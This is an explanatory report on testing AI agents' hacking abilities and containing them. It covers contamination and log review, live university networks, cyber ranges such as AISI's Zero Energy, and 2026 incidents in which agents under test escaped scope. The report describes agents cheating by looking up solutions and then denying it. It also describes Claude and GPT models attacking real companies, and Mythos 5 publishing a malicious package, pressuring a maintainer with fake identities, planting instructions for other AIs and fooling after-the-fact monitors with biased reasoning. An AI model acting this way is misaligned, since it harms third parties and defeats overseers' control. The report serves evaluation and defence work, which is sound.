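The main objection to blocking internet access is that real attackers can search the web. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, gave agents internet access in its cyber ranges for this reason, and so that they could download tools. An agent that can find the right software manual or a published attack may be dangerous even if it would fail without them, so blocking access could understate what a criminal could do with the same model.

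This argument strongly supports allowing general research, but gives little support for allowing write-ups of the test. A real attacker may find a published attack on an old version of ActiveMQ, but won't find a page listing the steps and secret string for one company's server. CAISI makes a similar distinction by defining improper access to include information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate.

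As a compromise, testers could give every agent the same saved collection of manuals, tools and public vulnerability reports. This would make the test easier to repeat, but testers would have to remove the write-ups, and the collection may leave out something a real attacker would find. Testers could also run each task with and without internet access, then discard the runs in which the agent looked up a write-up. Reporting both scores would show how much an agent gains from legitimate research, but would roughly double the cost.

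Open internet access can also let agents act against real people and organisations, as they did in 10 of 122 runs of a July 2026 test described in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access in each case and is building finer controls for its cyber ranges.

### Reading the logs

Reviewing logs can catch lookups without restricting the agent in advance. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs contained a successful solution found online. The review found three cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with the other models. Lee and colleagues found a far higher rate, probably in part because their prompt told the agent to search.

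CAISI had too many logs for people to read them all, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer received the log, a list of known forms of cheating with examples, and the intended solution. The system averaged the confidence of several reviewers and reported cases that scored at least 5 out of 10. People checked the successful cases, but the reviewers may have missed others.

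Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method of identifying unsupported flags, which was to search for keywords in the command that first revealed each flag. This marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those obtained through a real attack, so it barely distinguished between them. The same command can be legitimate analysis or a shortcut, depending on what came before it in the run.

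Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't reliable either. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study, every model tried to cheat in some runs, and searching for solutions online was a common method. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

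AISI also reviews logs by hand before publishing results, but this takes time and may become less effective as models cheat in less obvious ways. Even thorough review cannot reliably detect a remembered method, because the logs may not show where the method came from.

Testers also have to decide how to handle a run in which the agent looked up the solution. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the agent might have solved the task without the lookup. Excluding it can distort the average score if agents look up solutions mainly for hard tasks. Repeating the run with the solution blocked is fairer, but it takes more resources and the agent may find another copy.

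Readers need to know which approach testers chose. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 evaluation reports, benchmark papers and model documents, most of them not specifically about hacking. In 21 of these, the tested system had some way to look up answers, but only one document fully explained how the testers had controlled for this. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed on whether lookup was possible, so the exact count is uncertain. None of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish.

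## What do live networks and cyber ranges show that single containers do not?

A new container can stop an agent from remembering or looking up the solution, but it tests only part of a penetration tester's job. The agent usually faces one vulnerable application, knows where to find it and can stop once it has the flag. Tests on live networks and cyber ranges are more realistic but harder to control and repeat.

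### What one container leaves out

Single containers most obviously leave out the search for a vulnerable machine. A company may have thousands of machines, most with no weakness an attacker can use. An agent doesn't have time to try everything on every machine, so it has to judge which ones deserve attention. TermiBench tests this with harmless services, but only on a small scale.

Real attacks also tend to involve several steps. The first machine may contain nothing valuable except a password for a second one, which can reach a database that outsiders can't. Failures add up quickly over such a chain. If an agent completes each of $n$ steps with probability $p$, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of reaching the end is

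$P = p^n$

An agent that succeeds at 95% of single steps would complete only about 60% of ten-step attacks if one failed step ended the attack. Agents can often retry a step or find a way around it, but an agent with a high score on separate containers can still easily score much lower on a network.

Real networks also have employees who log in, move files and change settings, and their activity can hide an attack or leave misleading clues. Security staff and software may delete the attacker's programs or lock an account after several wrong passwords. An ordinary container doesn't react, so an agent that makes thousands of noisy attempts can do as well as one that makes a few careful ones.

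Crashes also matter more on a live network. If an attack crashes a container, the tester starts another, so the agent has no reason to be careful. The same attack on a company's server could stop a service that people rely on, and even a large scan for running machines can slow a network down.

Real systems don't contain flags either. The agent has to recognise a weakness, judge how serious it is and decide whether to keep looking.

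### People and agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) let agents and people attack the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. Seven of the subnets were open to the internet, and five required a private connection. Most machines ran Unix-like systems, but there were also a few Windows computers and various smaller devices.

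Ten security professionals, paid $2,000 each, competed against six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had developed. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model starts other agents to investigate several machines at once, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the remaining agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted, to match the time the professionals had.

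Each valid finding $i$ earned points for its technical complexity, $TC_i$, and its severity, $W_i$:

$S_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (TC_i + W_i)$

Severity scores ranged from one point for a minor observation to eight for a critical flaw. Complexity scores depended on how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit, and entrants scored more for exploiting it than for only confirming that it existed.

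| Entrant | Rank | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, the Cybench scaffold, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
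| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The other three agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while exploring the network. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, probably because of its scaffold and prompt.

The researchers devised the scoring rule themselves, but ARTEMIS's high rank doesn't depend much on it. The better version of ARTEMIS would have come second if scored on severity alone, and third if scored only on complexity or only on the number of valid findings. The winner had the advantage of studying the publicly accessible part of the network before receiving an official workstation.

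ARTEMIS was much less reliable than the professionals. Seven of its 22 submissions across both versions were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, it tried default passwords and reported a successful login because the server had returned a normal web page. The page was the login form again, which a person looking at a browser would have noticed.

The study's abstract compares ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, or $944 for the whole run, so it saved almost nothing. The ARTEMIS figures cover only model use, not the people who supervised the agents.

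Some results depended on oddities that a test designer might not have thought to include. Eight professionals found a serious flaw in TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer through a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor problems with the device and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that modern browsers block because its encryption is outdated. The professionals gave up on the server when their browsers failed, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line.

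Lin and colleagues also investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws. They gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours to find each of four flaws, with five levels of help. It found all four at least once, which suggests it could often exploit weaknesses it had failed to notice. It had only one attempt at each level, so luck may explain some of the results. For example, it found one website flaw with both a high and a low level of help, but not with a medium level.

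The lack of a flag may have affected the other agents more. Codex treated the task as finished after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent after just under two hours, although many flaws remained. These agents mostly reported problems that a standard scanner could find.

### Precautions on a working network

The university's rules for security research gave participants legal protection and prohibited seriously disruptive or destructive actions. A researcher watched each agent at all times and could end its process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the permitted part of the network or do anything unsafe.

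The supervision also made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether ARTEMIS could have avoided or survived a response. The test was also shorter than professional ones, which usually last one to two weeks and give people more time to build on their first findings.

### Why nobody can rerun the test

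A tester can delete a container and start an identical one, but can't do this with 8,000 machines that students and staff are using. Even if the university had saved a copy of every machine, restoring the copies would erase the users' recent work. The network also changes independently of the researchers, because the university scans it for vulnerabilities every month and sets deadlines for fixing them.

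The study itself also changed the network, because researchers reported the flaws to IT staff, who had fixed all of them by the time the paper appeared. A fix made between two sessions would have left the later participant with fewer flaws to find. The TinyPilot flaw, at least, can't have been fixed early, since eight of the ten professionals found it.

The professionals found 49 different flaws, but a new agent tested on the network today would encounter none of them unless someone had accidentally reintroduced one. If it found fewer flaws than ARTEMIS did, the agent might be weaker or the network might be more secure. The study is therefore useful for comparing its participants with each other, but it can't provide a fixed standard for later models.

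### Scoring findings without a complete list

Live tests also lack a complete list of the flaws to be found. In the university study, most of the flaws were each found by only one or two professionals, which suggests that many more remained undiscovered. Researchers could check whether a reported flaw was real, but could not calculate what share of all the flaws an agent had found.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to deal with this, with code called EthiBench. Testers first list the flaws they know about. A language model then compares each of the agent's findings with the list and marks every entry that could describe the same flaw. It can mark several entries, because reports are often vague.

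Next, an algorithm pairs findings with entries to produce as many matches as possible, using each finding and each entry no more than once. This stops an agent from earning extra credit by reporting the same flaw repeatedly. Testers can then calculate two standard measures:

$\text{precision} = \dfrac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{all findings}} \qquad \text{recall} = \dfrac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{flaws on the list}}$

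Suppose the list contains flaws A, B and C, and an agent submits three findings. The first could match A or B, the second could match only A, and the third matches nothing. The algorithm pairs the first with B and the second with A, so precision and recall are both 2/3. If it had paired the first with A, the second would have gone unmatched and the agent would have lost credit for a correct finding.

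The third finding might be a false alarm or a real flaw the testers missed. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review such findings and add the real ones to the list. If this one is real, the agent's precision rises to 3/3 and its recall to 3/4. The longer list also lowers the recall of any earlier agent that missed the new flaw, so testers need to rescore old results automatically after each update.

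Recall still measures only the share of known flaws that an agent finds, and an agent with unusual findings looks worse until someone reviews them. The language model may also match reports incorrectly. But for a target with many weaknesses, this scoring method is more informative than a single flag because it gives credit for several discoveries and counts false alarms.

Conde and colleagues also recommend combining the findings of repeated runs. An agent that finds a different five flaws in each run may be more useful to a company than one that always finds the same six, but reporting only the average would favour the second agent.

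Five of the six authors work at Ethiack, which sells penetration testing, so they have a commercial interest in how customers judge these agents. A method that rewards broad, repeated testing may also suit the company's business. The researchers have published their code and lists of flaws, so others can check the method on their own targets.

### A network made of containers

Cyber ranges fall between single containers and live networks. They can include many machines, long attacks and active defences, but their owner can still reset everything between runs.

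*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 internal machines. Each network consists of linked Docker containers, so containers can simulate a whole network, even though most container tests are limited to one application. The agent starts with only the address of the entry point and has to take over as many machines as it can.

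Only 43 of the machines are on an intended route of attack, and the other 113 are decoys. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services that reveal an attacker's presence. In others, an AI defender monitors for repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Some machines restart during the test, so an agent that hasn't prepared a way back in loses its access.

The benchmark has a separate set of 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. The researchers added 36 of the flaws, another 56 were already public, and 18 were previously undisclosed. For these applications, the oracle checks both the effect of an attack and the address of the vulnerable page, so an agent can't get credit for one flaw by exploiting another of the same type. On the networks, it checks for marker files on each machine.

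Six combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task three times, without hints. They had up to 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, with a two-hour limit in both cases.

| Model and scaffold | Web flaws exploited: average | Web flaws exploited in any of three attempts | Network machines taken over: average | Network machines taken over in any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
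| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network percentages cover only some of the 156 machines. GPT-5.5's 31.7% fits an average of 13 out of 41, so the calculation seems to leave out the decoys and two other machines. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 also exclude 12 attempts in which it refused to continue.

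Searching for flaws was a major difficulty. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the web flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. When agents knew which pages were vulnerable, the success rate rose by up to 21.8 percentage points. Even with more detailed hints, GPT-5.5 reached only 33.0% on the web applications and 46.3% on the networks, so poor searching didn't explain all its failures.

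Agents also had trouble connecting the steps of an attack. In one network, they broke into an internal wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords. One of those passwords would have given them access to source code, where they could have found a flaw in another application. This would have been a complete success in a test that ended with control of the wiki.

The defences were another difference from an ordinary container test. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could often alter the file and regain access. But they kept setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. If a security team had been responding, it might have stopped the attack.

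Even a network that researchers build themselves can contain flaws they don't know about. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The automatic oracle gives no credit for flaws that aren't on Liu and colleagues' list, so the researchers checked such discoveries by hand. The scoring problem that Conde and colleagues describe can therefore also occur in a controlled environment.

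### The UK's ranges

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. It also reports three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, although press reports disagree on that figure. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved this simulated industrial control system.

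With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. In such a long attack, a small improvement in the success rate at each step can also greatly increase the share of attempts completed. If one failed step ended the attempt, an agent would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% to complete 60%.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

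The network has separate systems for office work, administration and research, so taking over the office computers doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the research ones. Other protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, measures to secure internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs.

The agents started on a Kali Linux machine, with no internet access and no login details for the network. They had to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account of the research systems. This gave AISI a clear test of success without requiring any particular method.

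Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. Before the test, nobody at AISI could run a known solution to confirm that the task was possible. If every model had failed, the researchers couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. The successes settled this:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
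| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault interrupted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) contrasts the five months AISI spent preparing the range with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took to solve it, but that was the model's fastest run. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* lists that run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and the longest at almost 59 hours. It adds that the cost estimates exclude the computers that hosted the network.

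The two Astra models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this kind of original security research on its earlier ranges. A container with a well-known CVE would have given the models little reason to do it.

### How realistic was Zero Energy?

A mistake in the router's settings made the task easier than AISI had intended. It made the models' connections appear to come from inside the network, so the models could reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. The results therefore measure what the models could do with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test future models from both outside and inside the network.

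Other features of the tests helped the models. Nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in its virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

Some of the missing realism may have made the task harder. The network was small and had no real users or forgotten old systems, which often give attackers a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He also warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

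AISI describes its findings as a floor for the models' abilities, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results. This is reasonable for technical skill on such a network, but less convincing for success in real attacks, where defenders could detect and stop an agent that would otherwise have reached its goal.

### Realism or access?

The four tests offer different combinations of realism and control:

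| Test | Defenders | Known route to the goal | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University network | IT staff, who let suspicious actions continue | No | Nobody, in the same state |
| AgentCyberRange | Antivirus software, honeypots or an AI defender on some networks | Yes | Anyone with enough computing power |
| The Last Ones | Weak defences | Yes | AISI |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection, but no security staff | No | AISI |

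AISI can rerun its ranges with each new model, which the university researchers can't do with their network. But the range designs are private, so other teams can't check them for mistakes. The experts who built and reviewed Zero Energy missed the router error in it, and outsiders know about the error only because AISI disclosed it.

Another organisation could commission a similar range. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI, as well as custom ones, and quotes AISI thanking it for its work. A similar range would help show whether AISI's general conclusion holds elsewhere, but it wouldn't reproduce the original score.

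Liu and colleagues have published their networks, so anyone can rerun AgentCyberRange and inspect its oracle, though contamination may become a problem if models train on them. AgentCyberRange can't replace AISI's Zero Energy range, because it doesn't cover attacks on Windows domains, the centrally managed networks that Zero Energy was designed to imitate. Using both therefore gives better evidence than using either alone.

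### The same agents on both kinds of target

The university study allows a limited comparison between containers and a live network, because Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench. It solved 48.6% of the tasks there, and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%. These figures fit 18 and 17 successes on 37 tasks, so the two agents performed almost equally on Cybench.

On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and came seventh, while CyAgent scored 19.4 and came last among the entrants with any findings. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model to plan and to keep working for many hours, but doesn't give it more security knowledge. Planning and persistence are a much larger advantage on a network with thousands of machines than on a short puzzle.

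With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, 45.9% to 35%, but did slightly worse on the live network. Each combination of agent and model had only one run on that network, so the reversal may be due to chance. The much larger gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is better evidence that container scores can miss important differences.

AISI's results support the same conclusion, though less directly. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on individual network-attack tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Different organisations ran these tests, so differences in set-up may explain part of the contrast.

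Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. Both findings could be correct, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had some of its protections turned off.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of using a live network, because the tasks also differed greatly: Cybench consists of short puzzles with flags, while the university test was an open-ended search. A clearer experiment would give the same agents the same goal on a live network and on a container copy of it. Lin and colleagues plan to build runnable copies of such environments, which would make this experiment possible.

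## How well have isolated tests contained the agents?

A test on private machines protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach them from there. In the summer of 2026, AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people. In most of these cases, the testers had left an internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose, so the agents got out without breaking through any barrier.

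### What containment requires

A hacking test has to keep the attacker inside a network to protect people outside it, whereas security teams normally try to keep attackers out. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which the testing company Irregular published in August 2026 after some of its own tests had gone wrong, notes that few existing tools are suited to keeping an attacker in.

The basic measure is to block all outgoing traffic except what the test needs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks outside testers to allow only one outside connection by default, to the service that runs the model, and to keep the access keys for that service out of the agent's reach. Containers are a weaker boundary than virtual machines, so a tester can also run the whole exercise inside a virtual machine.

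Blocking rules can contain mistakes, so before each evaluation the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test and confirm that the attempt fails. Earlier checks aren't enough, because someone may have changed the settings since the last evaluation. The check has to cover every machine the agent might take over, not only the one it starts on. Anthropic also recommends a harder check, in which the model under test tries to escape while people watch closely, ideally inside a second sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

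If a made-up company in an exercise shares its name with a real one, an agent that reaches the internet may attack the real one. Testers can safely use address endings such as .test and .example for targets, because internet standards reserve them and they never lead to a public website. The company's name may still match a real business, and someone may register a matching address after the tester has chosen the name. Irregular therefore recommends checking names again before every run. Invented software packages need a similar check against public registries.

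Agents are also more likely to go outside the exercise when the task is broken. Anthropic has found that they often look for another way to finish if a target is offline or can't be solved, so it asks testers to confirm beforehand that a solution exists. Checking that a target responds makes tests safer as well as scores fairer. The rule is hard to apply to a range like AISI's Zero Energy, which had no known route to the goal, but the agents there had no internet access.

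The prompt should list the permitted targets and phrase its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the network turns out to be open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, the model has a reason to treat every real website as part of the exercise. A prompt cannot block an agent's access, so it only supplements the network rules.

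A monitor should compare the agent's commands and traffic with the permitted scope while the agent works, because a review the next day can't undo an attack. Under Anthropic's rules for outside testers, any violation ends the run and alerts a person. The monitor Anthropic built for its own tests blocks suspicious actions before the agent can carry them out.

If the isolation fails, the tester needs to find out which other runs had the same fault. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for companies that buy such tests, compares this to investigating a software failure months later, when engineers need to know which version ran, with which settings, and who approved it. A log of the agent's commands may not record these details, so the tester should save the network configuration with every run.

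### The tests at Irregular

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

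| Model | Runs | Design fault, besides the open connection | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise named a software package that didn't exist in the real public registry | No, and it kept describing the internet as simulated |
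| An internal research model | 1 | The model couldn't reach its intended target | Yes, once it concluded that the system it had entered was real |

Anthropic said in July that the first case had the most serious impact, but it later judged the behaviour of Mythos 5 the most worrying. In that first case, the four Opus 4.7 runs obtained passwords, similar credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under the missing name, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. The research model scanned about 9,000 addresses before it got into one company's application.

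The open internet connection was the most important fault, because without it the others could not have harmed anyone outside the test. Anthropic lists several measures that could have caught it, including checking every internet path, monitoring tests live and reviewing the logs more thoroughly. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of logs afterwards.

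The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic found the runs on 24 July, the day after it began its review, and neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. So testers can't assume a test was sealed just because nobody has complained. The review followed a separate case in July, in which OpenAI agents left an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents at Irregular, by contrast, had no barrier to overcome.

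In August, while collecting logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that the first search in its review had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. The incident had gone undiscovered for about seven months, which is a good reason to record each run's network settings.

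Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A simple search for web addresses and other signs of internet use picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, although Claude is Anthropic's own model. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to other logs and to Anthropic's staff.

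### Can testers rely on a model to stop?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and attributed the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

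The change is based mainly on experiments in which researchers restarted the recorded runs from chosen points and altered the evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

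The research model's decision to stop looks less encouraging because the model continued the attack in most reruns of similar experiments. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A prompt with a clear scope might therefore have helped in the most damaging case, but it would have been a poor safeguard against Mythos 5.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to be tested without a closed network. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so they could behave differently on the real internet.

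Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried several monitors on the recorded incidents and found that its new live ones reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because its claims about a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A record of network connections doesn't depend on the model's explanation, so it is a useful second check. All these monitors were tested on known incidents and may do worse on a new kind of failure.

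### Irregular's explanation and its critics

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had found and used credentials for a real website and attacked it during a test at Irregular, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports a similar breach by a model from Meta. Three competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had relied on Irregular, so a fault in its environment could affect all of them.

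Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company, but missed this one because the website was little known. The prompt gave the agents the target's internal address, and nearly all of them stayed within the simulated network. The problem occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular adds that monitoring is difficult because hacking-test logs are full of suspicious-looking activity, most of it legitimate.

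Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with Irregular's figure. But both totals include many runs that may have had little to do with the faulty exercises. The risk was probably much higher in runs that were connected and in which the agent couldn't finish its task normally.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found Irregular's postmortem inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it gave no dates for corrective measures, named nobody responsible for them and set no criteria for judging whether they had worked. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests.

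The most serious gap is that Irregular doesn't say how many incidents there were. It describes the public disclosures as one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The shared cause may have been the internet connection, but fixing one exercise wouldn't have fixed the others.

Some of the criticism is less convincing. Woodward saw a contradiction between Irregular's reference to a single issue and its later mention of many incidents at several organisations, but the later phrase could include the cases at AISI and Hugging Face. The Record reports that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular states in its account that they had been told, though it gives no details.

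### The 122 connected runs

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access. In late July 2026, it ran seven models on an old and a new cyber range to compare the ranges. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that AISI had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run:

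| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

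The prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and some systems that they weren't, but it gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs it also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that there was no solution within the permitted scope. A broken task therefore contributed here too, but it can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions.

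AISI's sandbox partly worked. No agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems, but a sandbox with an open internet connection protects the tester much better than it protects everyone else. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, about three days after the first unsanctioned action. The incidents at Irregular took far longer to discover, but a monitor designed for the test could have alerted AISI sooner.

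The open connection also undermined the experiment. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left accounts and files they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

Testers can reset every container between runs but not the internet, so an agent that started later in the series could have had help that earlier ones lacked. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, and 9 out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity.

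### Should agents have internet access?

Irregular argues, as AISI did for its cyber ranges, that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. If a closed test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, the developer might release it with protections that are too weak. AISI had judged the risk of access acceptable with earlier models, but admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

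This argument doesn't excuse the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models should have had no internet access in those tests, so nobody had decided that realism was worth the risk. But the argument matters for future tests, particularly of long attacks in which the agent has to find and download its own tools.

InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter that asks organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default. Its 499 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If a model stays connected, they want its permissions to reflect how hard its behaviour is to predict. They also propose an international body to set containment standards, and public records of failures.

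Isolation also makes monitoring much easier. In a closed test, any connection to an outside address is a violation, so a simple rule can end the run. In a connected test, the monitor has to tell whether an agent is downloading a tool or preparing to attack a third party, which Irregular found very difficult.

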